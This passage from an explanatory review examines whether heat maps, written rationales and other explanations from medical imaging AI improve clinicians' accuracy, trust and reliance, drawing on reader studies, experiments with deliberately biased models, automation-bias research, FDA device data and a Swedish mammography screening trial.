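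In the four studies with an unaided condition, the prediction alone produced between 84% and 87% of the total improvement. Adding the explanation produced a small further improvement in all five studies, which is some evidence that explanations help a little. However, at least four of the studies always showed the explanation last, and practice or another look at the image would also improve results. Researchers could separate these effects by giving half of the participants the explanation first, or by randomly assigning different people to each condition.

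### Trust, confidence and reliance

To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues used a standard score called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the network estimates 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the sonographer kept the first estimate, and 1 means the sonographer adopted the network's. The average weight was 0.65 with the network's estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, but the difference was not significant.

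They also had to define appropriate reliance, since no one's estimate is exactly right in this task. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the true age than the clinician's first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference.

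If anything, trust fell when clinicians were shown explanations, although Nicolson's team had expected it to rise and so increase reliance and accuracy. On a scale of 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose significantly, but only from 3.33 to 3.39, and by then they were doing the task for the third time.

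The 2024 melanoma study is the best evidence in this group that explanations can raise trust. Chanda and colleagues report that trust in the network's diagnoses rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3% when clinicians saw the explanation. But the averages given elsewhere in the paper imply smaller increases of roughly 3.5% each, from about 6.7 to 7.0 points for trust and from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence.

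The larger percentages probably come from averaging the relative change for each image. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (a 100% increase) and another falls from 4 to 2 (a 50% decrease), the average change is a 25% increase, even though the mean rating is the same. The rise in trust was statistically significant, but a hospital should expect only a modest change.

Confidence can rise without any change in reliance when a clinician already agrees with the network. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion is a melanoma, and the network agrees and outlines the grey area that worried the dermatologist. The dermatologist becomes more confident, but the diagnosis stays the same. Such agreement is common. In the 2024 study, clinicians agreed with the network on 77% of images before they saw any explanation and on 79.5% with the explanation.

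Trust ratings also depend heavily on whether the clinician agrees with the network. The same clinicians gave the network an average trust score of 7.55 when its diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it didn't. They trusted its uncertain predictions about as much as its confident ones (6.96 against 6.95), even when they could see how certain it was. Ratings of this kind measure agreement at least as much as they measure clinicians' judgment of the network's quality.

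Clinicians can rely heavily on a network even when they trust it only moderately. The sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetus and had no training in doing it by eye. The network's average error on its own was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 for the sonographers. A clinician who feels unsure may rely on such a network without trusting it much, like the bank customer in the earlier example.

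Accuracy and confidence also don't always rise together. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on a hard task were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with an AI's answer and 48.8% with explanations as well, although their confidence had risen. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics became more confident with an interpretable system but not significantly more accurate. The study compared the system with no AI at all, so it can't show whether the explanation or the prediction raised their confidence. The ophthalmologists in the retinopathy study became more accurate with AI, while their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, which was not a significant change.

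Questionnaires may miss some effects of explanations entirely. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they compared it with typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation influenced them.

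### Why readers respond differently

The effect of explanations varied widely between individuals, which averages don't show. Explanations reduced the error of six of Nicolson's ten participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased it for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. In the 2024 melanoma study, 52 clinicians did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. In the 2025 study, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

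Chance explains some of this variation. Participants in the 2024 study rated about 15 images each, so one lucky guess could move a clinician from "worse" to "better". The sonographers each assessed 65 images per stage, so their scores are steadier, and their comments suggest that some of the differences between them were real.

One of the two participants who improved most wrote that the explanation showed which area the network was looking at, which increased trust and understanding. This participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% of images. Another participant stopped looking at the predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days. Because the network was much more accurate than the clinicians, an explanation that led a clinician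 to rely on it less was likely to make their estimates worse, even if their criticism of the explanation was fair.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match how some participants think. Sonographers work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, whereas the network compared image regions by overall similarity. None of the ten participants had used heat maps before, and one was confused that the network sometimes compared the back of a skull with the front. The participants' methods also varied, and each used about eight kinds of image feature during the study.

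Other researchers have also found that the form of the explanation matters. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of systems for determining how far a cancer has spread, reports from interviews that one type of explanation produced the strongest trust because it followed clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. An abstract format often undermined trust. The 2026 systematic review describes an experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak with 28 clinicians, in which increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions had no significant effect on trust and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

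Results are mixed on whether experience predicts which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) benefited slightly more. The 2025 study found no link between benefit and years of experience. In chest X-ray research by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most, and experts did not benefit significantly. These studies measured experience differently and used different explanations, so their results may not actually contradict each other.

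Nicolson's team also tried to predict who would benefit from the explanations, but age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this. The only significant predictor was whether participants said afterwards that the explanations had helped. With only ten participants, the team could have missed a moderate effect of experience. A hospital might still do better to test its own clinicians with and without explanations than to guess from their seniority.

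### Do clinicians withhold trust without an explanation?

Clinicians changed many of their decisions after seeing only a network's prediction. Their behaviour therefore contradicts the first part of the claim about explanations, that clinicians will hold back from a network that gives no reasons. The share of the sonographers' estimates that fell within the network's range rose from 35% to 70% before they saw any explanation. The neurosurgeons, ophthalmologists and dermatologists also made most of their gains from the prediction alone.

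The evidence that explanations help is stronger for clinicians' attitudes than for their accuracy. Explanations slightly raised reported trust in the largest of these experiments, though not among the sonographers or in the breast cancer study. Clinicians also still say they want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

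One of Nicolson's participants, like some clinicians in the surveys and interviews, would accept proof of accuracy instead of an explanation, calling it "as much explanation as I need to use it confidently". Jin and colleagues showed the neurosurgeons the network's test results beforehand, which may be one reason they followed its predictions so readily.

Reader studies probably overstate how readily clinicians accept unexplained advice. The participants are volunteers, and clinicians who refuse to use opaque networks may not sign up. Only 35 of the 236 eligible people Jin's team contacted took part, and about two thirds of those who described their attitude to AI were interested or excited. Trust is usually defined as involving vulnerability, which is mostly missing from these studies because no patient suffers if a participant follows a wrong prediction. Lebovitz and her colleagues found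 that two of three hospital departments treating real patients set unexplained results aside.

Reader studies are also short. None of the 51 studies in the systematic review examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on a network, or whether they eventually stop looking at its explanations. The experiments therefore can't show whether an explanation matters more in the first week, when a clinician has seen few of the network's mistakes, than after a year of use.

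## Experiments with wrong or biased networks

An explanation protects patients from a network's shortcut only if it leads clinicians to stop following the network when they should. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong output. Most alter the advice for individual cases or choose cases that the network gets wrong. Few have tried a systematically biased model, which is more like a network that relies on hospital tags. The mixed safety results in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* may be partly due to differences in how the experiments introduced errors.

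### A model that diagnosed pneumonia by age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

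Participants assessed the first two patients without help, which gave a baseline. For the next six, they saw a model's rating for each disease, and for the last patient, they received advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

Some ratings came from a standard model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

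Baseline accuracy was 73%. The Hospitalist gives the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Rating alone | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In 100 judgments, clinicians would get 73 right unaided, about 62 with the biased model, and about 64 with the biased model and its heat maps. The heat maps prevented roughly 2 of the 11 extra mistakes, which was not a statistically significant difference. They added 1.5 percentage points to accuracy with the standard model and 2.2 with the biased one, so they were only slightly more useful for warning clinicians about a biased model than for helping them use a standard one.

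Clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have, even though they had each patient's history, laboratory results and X-ray.

### Why the heat maps gave so little protection

The researchers had expected participants to notice the problem. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps were meant to be obvious, with the model completely focused on areas unrelated to the disease.

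One possible reason is that few participants knew a model could be biased in this way. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts may see a highlighted bone as a quirk of the software. Similarly, in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo's team, only people who had been warned rejected the faulty network.

Jabbour also pointed out that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means. In the age example, a clinician would have to see that the highlight is on bone, remember that bones thin with age, infer that the model is using age, and decide that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia in this patient. The last step is hard because pneumonia is more common in old people. A highlighted hospital tag requires less reasoning, so radiologists might do better with tags than these participants did with bones.

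The participants were also not radiologists and were younger than average for their profession. They saw only six patients with AI ratings, and some of those ratings came from the standard model, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The results therefore apply more to a ward doctor who glances at an unfamiliar heat map than to a radiologist who has used the same network for a year.

### How strongly wrong advice pulls

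Clinicians often follow wrong advice that comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

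| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions also help, so the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

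*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which false AI marks affected inexperienced readers but had no measured effect on very experienced ones. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Of the scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on very experienced readers.

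Wrong advice can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is right, and an experiment that records only diagnoses would miss this effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging saw incorrect risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

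### Boxes and typical examples

Prinster and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of them. One kind of explanation drew boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other showed a typical example of the diagnosis from the training data next to the patient's X-ray.

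| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better answers when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, and about three out of four answers were wrong with either kind of explanation. In one case, the simulated AI reported a nodule in the lung of a patient with a broken rib, and only 8 of 58 physicians found the fracture, compared with 87 of 161 who were given correct advice.

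Physicians also spent less time on advice with boxes, about 19 seconds, compared with 23 without them. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they call "simple trust", which is high when someone quickly adopts the AI's answer. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. A box shows physicians where to look, which saves time when the disease is there but may also discourage them from searching the rest of the image.

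Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. Radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand, so the experiment measured how persuasive a plausible explanation is, and none of the explanations exposed a real fault in a network's reasoning.

### Written explanations and heat maps

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used explanations from a real network and included a condition without any. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed the AI's finding alone, and the others added a Grad-CAM heat map, a written explanation, or both. The order of the blocks was random, and the researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

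Overall, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who had only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the heat map.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, on a scale of 1 to 7. This rating says nothing about faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues combined the ratings with the correctness of the advice:

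| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: the clinician has a clue to the mistake | Misleading: the clinician tends to agree |
| Right advice | Confusing: the clinician may reject it | Convincing: the clinician tends to agree |

In one case, the AI wrongly reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but its poor explanations helped participants spot the error. In another, it wrongly reported bleeding in the lung with good explanations, and participants tended to believe it. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a good written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

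Text and heat map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation. When quality and correctness didn't match, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

That mismatch is a problem for catching shortcuts one patient at a time. When the tag network is right about a patient and a faithful heat map highlights the tag, the case falls into the "confusing" group, and the clinician may reject a correct diagnosis. Noticing the tag helps only if the clinician reports it and someone investigates the network.

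The participants liked the text best and the heat maps least. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the researchers had made all four models equally accurate. A hospital that chose explanations by asking its doctors would probably have picked text, which made participants most likely to accept mistakes.

### Experiments in which heat maps helped

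Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report the main positive result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked radiologists to judge whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, and randomly assigned them to see either an AI's score alone or the score with a heat map. The radiologists made 5,650 assessments, equivalent to 113 people reading every image. Those with heat maps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards did 7.7 points better with heat maps.

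Different people worked under each condition, so the study avoided a weakness of many reader studies, in which the same people see the heat maps second. Hatherley and colleagues quote the researchers as saying that people with heat maps were more likely to follow predictions when they were right and also "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong."

However, the AI made only five wrong predictions. Of the 50 X-rays, 7 showed a lesion. The AI found 71.4% of these and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, which means it missed 2 of the 7 lesions and raised false alarms on 3 of the 43 other images. If the radiologists' performance was also measured by balanced accuracy, each lesion found added 7.1 points and each healthy image cleared added only 1.2, so an average gain of 4.7 points could come from fewer than one extra lesion found per radiologist.

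The radiologists without heat maps saw only a single number from 0 to 100 for the whole X-ray, and a value below 90 meant that the AI suspected at least one lesion. The heat map added the location, so a radiologist could check whether the highlighted spot showed a lesion or normal tissue without understanding the network's reasoning.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 mammography experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which heat maps also helped. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale that radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. When the AI's recommendation appeared first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without a heat map and 17.8% with one. The least experienced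 benefited most, but even the most experienced made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with heat maps.

This result is less impressive if the heat maps came from the unaltered network, as seems likely. A recommendation that the researchers had changed by hand might then appear with a heat map that didn't fit it. This conflict wouldn't arise with a network misled by a shortcut, because it produces the heat map and the recommendation from the same calculation. The heat maps also always came in the last round, though the rounds were at least a month apart.

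### Under-reliance on correct advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Every participant read each scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Ignoring correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice. Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed.

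*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the same design and number of participants, which appears to be the published version. The advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with reading alone. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the comparison includes the effect of the prediction, so it doesn't show how much the annotations contributed. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time.

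Whether rejecting right predictions or accepting wrong ones does more harm depends partly on how often the network is wrong. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the right ones results in 4 mistakes, and accepting 30% of the wrong ones results in 3. If a shortcut failed at a new hospital and half of the predictions were wrong, the same rates would result in 2.5 wrong rejections and 7.5 wrong acceptances. Annotations that encourage clinicians to accept advice are therefore helpful when the network is good but could be dangerous when it is bad.

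### Explanations written by language models

Two larger experiments tested explanations from general-purpose language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw output from GPT-4, an old model by 2026, in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

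| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the single diagnosis.

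Part of the reasoning format's advantage over the single diagnosis came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. Radiologists also followed correct advice somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning. The advantage remained significant after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice, but not when the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the reasoning group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how physicians detect errors.

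In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same written explanations seemed to affect the public and doctors differently. The researchers asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. Participants saw a prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

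Text explanations changed lay people's accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 when the AI was wrong. The prediction alone raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever the explanation, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

That description is too generous, because the physicians on their own named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Their accuracy could not fall much further, so wrong advice could have replaced one wrong answer with another without lowering it. A test of resilience needs a task that doctors usually get right on their own, as the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did.

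The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images the AI got right. This measure has a similar problem, because each participant saw only two or three images with wrong AI predictions. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each would get all of them wrong roughly 70 to 80% of the time, and would then probably count as deferential.

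*Nature Medicine* published the experiment in August 2026. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. In the preprint, their gain was 8.1 points smaller with text than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant.

### Why a wrong lesion is easier to catch than a shortcut

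These results look contradictory until one compares what the clinicians had to notice.

| Experiment | What made the advice wrong | Effect of the explanation when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | The network's own errors on lung lesions | Radiologists overruled more errors |
| Pesapane's team, reported by AuntMinnieEurope | Recommendations shifted by one category | Radiologists followed half as many errors |
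| Kayser and colleagues | The network's own errors on several findings | Text made clinicians less accurate than heat maps did |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's own errors | Reasoning made little difference, a list of five increased errors |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A systematic bias, such as age | Heat maps gave no significant protection |

When a network falsely reports a lung lesion, the heat map shows which spot it flagged. Radiologists have years of practice in judging whether a spot on the lung is a lesion, so they can correct the network without thinking about how it works.

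A shortcut is a fault in the network's general rule. To detect it, a clinician has to treat the heat map as evidence about the network and then decide what that implies for this patient. Few clinicians have practised this. The patient's condition may not reveal the fault either, because a network with a shortcut often gives the correct diagnosis.

The heat map also has to highlight the artifact, and computed tests on planted artifacts show that it may not. Even a perfect heat map's usefulness depends on where the clinician works. At the hospital that tags every X-ray, each of the tag network's false alarms comes with a highlighted tag, and an attentive radiologist could quickly notice the pattern. Explanations are least likely to help at the hospital without tags, because there is no tag to highlight. The network misses every case there, and these are the most dangerous mistakes the shortcut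 causes.

This account fits the experiments, but no one has tested it directly. The studies differ in their participants, tasks and explanations as well as in the type of fault. Jabbour's participants were mostly ward clinicians, while the best results for heat maps came from radiologists. To isolate the effect of the type of fault, researchers could give the same radiologists one network with ordinary errors and one that relies on a hospital tag, and compare how often heat maps lead them to overrule each.

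### Deciding before seeing the AI

The most common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for this because more participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher. But once both groups had seen the same information, their final accuracy did not differ significantly, and the measure of deference is weak for physicians who seldom know the answer.

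Pesapane's experiment gives little support either. Without heat maps, radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations when the AI's answer came first. When it came second, they changed a correct initial diagnosis to match an altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases. The two figures measure slightly different behaviour, but the second shows that radiologists may abandon a correct diagnosis they have already made.

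Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A clinician who holds on to a first impression avoids a bad network's errors but also misses a good network's corrections. Even if deciding first doesn't improve decisions, it leaves a record of the clinician's independent judgment, which a hospital needs to measure whether reliance on the network is appropriate.

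### Showing alternatives

Hatherley and colleagues' suggestion to show clinicians several explanations is an example of "frictional AI", which deliberately makes advice harder to accept. A clinician who sees reasons for two diagnoses has to choose between them. Showing the evidence for and against a single diagnosis, as one of the safety studies with a good result did, has a similar aim.

Offering physicians more diagnoses does not necessarily make them think more. In the Spitzer experiment, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses adopted the first one in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Each diagnosis came with a short justification but no evidence against it, so the list is a poor test of explanations that present both sides.

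Combining text with a heat map did better in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Clinicians can check what the text says about the X-ray against the area the heat map highlights. If the text describes an opacity in the lower right lung but the heat map highlights the collarbone, something is wrong. This check would help clinicians notice a network's reliance on a tag only if the text and the heat map disagreed. Participants also took longer with the combination, at 43 seconds per image instead of 36.

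### Warning about uncertainty

A system could also tell clinicians when it is unsure. In Strong and colleagues' review, 53 studies included explanations or displays of uncertainty, with both good and bad effects. In Prinster's experiment, the simulated AI stated a confidence between 65% and 94%. When its advice was correct, boxes worked better than typical examples for non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so low confidence didn't indicate that the advice was wrong, and the experiment couldn't show whether a well-calibrated warning would help.

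Even a well-calibrated warning gives clinicians little protection against shortcuts. A network that has learned to associate tags with disease will assign high confidence to images that contain a tag. This confidence becomes misleading at a new hospital, where clinicians would most need the warning.

### Warning about a known fault

Training might address the reason Jabbour's participants missed the bias. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists about common AI failures and discussing cases in which they disagreed with the AI. The recommendation seems sensible, although the team's experiment didn't test it. Clinicians would learn from general training that shortcuts exist, but they would still have to recognize one from a heat map during a busy shift.

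A specific warning is much easier for clinicians to use. Given the warning "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", a clinician could apply it to every patient in that age group without interpreting highlighted bones. Someone has to find the fault first, so Jabbour recommends careful validation to identify biased behaviour before a hospital starts using a model. A developer who knows enough to write such a warning can usually also try to correct the model.

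## What hospitals have adopted and what regulators require

Products without explanations have spread, so clinicians do not adopt only networks whose reasoning they can see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, of the AI devices that companies may market. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it in September 2026, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. Not all of these are diagnostic networks, because the radiology category also includes software that sharpens images or measures organs. The list may also miss some devices, since the FDA compiles it from publicly available information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

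Companies brought 1,553 of the 1,614 devices (96%) to market through the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one. A new tool can therefore qualify by matching an older one that gives no explanation. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Few devices have the evidence that reliabilists would accept in place of an explanation. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed unregistered trials, but probably too few to change this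 conclusion.

### How many radiologists use AI

Authorisation allows a company to sell a device but does not show that anyone uses it. The figures on use are older and come from voluntary surveys. About 30% of radiologists in a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology used AI in their practice. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 274 of 572 respondents (48%) were using it and another 25% planned to.

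The two surveys covered different populations, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of growth. Radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Neither figure shows which products respondents used or whether those products explained their output.

### What the products display

US device regulations treat software differently depending on what it does with an image. Triage software alerts clinicians to a scan that may show something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain. Under section 892.2080 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a device in this class does not mark or highlight any location in the original image, so it moves a patient up the list without showing the radiologist where the suspected problem is or why the network flagged it. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes an FDA-cleared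 product that triages 14 conditions from a single CT scan.

Other products mark suspicious regions, estimate the probability of disease, or do both. A mark doesn't show which image features led the product to flag a region, though it is easy to mistake for an explanation.

| What the user sees | Question it answers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Which patient should I look at first? | The final diagnosis |
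| Score | How suspicious is this image? | The final diagnosis, over many patients |
| Location mark | Where is the suspected lesion? | A biopsy or an expert's outline |
| Explanation | What in the image led the network to suspect it? | Changing the image and running the network again |

A mark is part of the network's output. Developers can train a detection network on images in which radiologists have outlined lesions, and the network then outputs locations with scores. If a biopsy finds cancer at the marked spot, it confirms the mark, whatever cues the network used, but it can't confirm an explanation, because an explanation is a claim about the network.

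According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images have learned characteristics of that equipment and performed worse on other makes. A network could also learn to associate a machine with cancer if most of the cancers in its training data came from that machine. It might then score the same shadow in the breast at 60 out of 100 on another manufacturer's machine and 85 on that one, and the software would circle the shadow both times. A radiologist can judge whether the shadow looks like cancer, but can't see that the machine added 25 points to the score.

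The same review calls the coloured region that a radiologist sees over a suspected lung nodule a saliency map, but it may instead be the detector's own output. The two can look identical on screen, so a hospital that wants to know which it has bought needs to ask the company how the software produces the overlay.

Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Authorised imaging products in the US therefore do not yet include written rationales like those vision-language models produce, although clinicians could still use general-purpose chatbots on their own.

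### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on outcomes from using a neural network in breast screening comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Swedish screening. In the other group, radiologists used an AI system, which also determined how many of them read each mammogram.

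Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with no more false alarms. The rest were diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference matters because some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

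An earlier report on the trial, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in The Lancet Oncology in 2023, describes how the radiologists used the AI system, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score for every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious findings.

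They therefore had a score and sometimes a location, but no explanation of why the network flagged an area as suspicious. The trial shows that radiologists can work productively with such a system in a real screening programme. It can't show whether the marks were necessary or whether explanations would have improved the results, because every radiologist in the AI group had the same display. A good result in Sweden also doesn't rule out that the network relies on a shortcut that would fail on another country's equipment.

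Screening programmes are considering wider use of AI scores. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The Norwegian researchers proposed sending only examinations with high AI scores to a radiologist for a second reading. In their retrospective data, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

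Blake reports that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports on normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries, but it doesn't show that any screening programme uses the software this way. If one does, the people who run the programme will decide whether to trust the software.

### Heat maps in an emergency department

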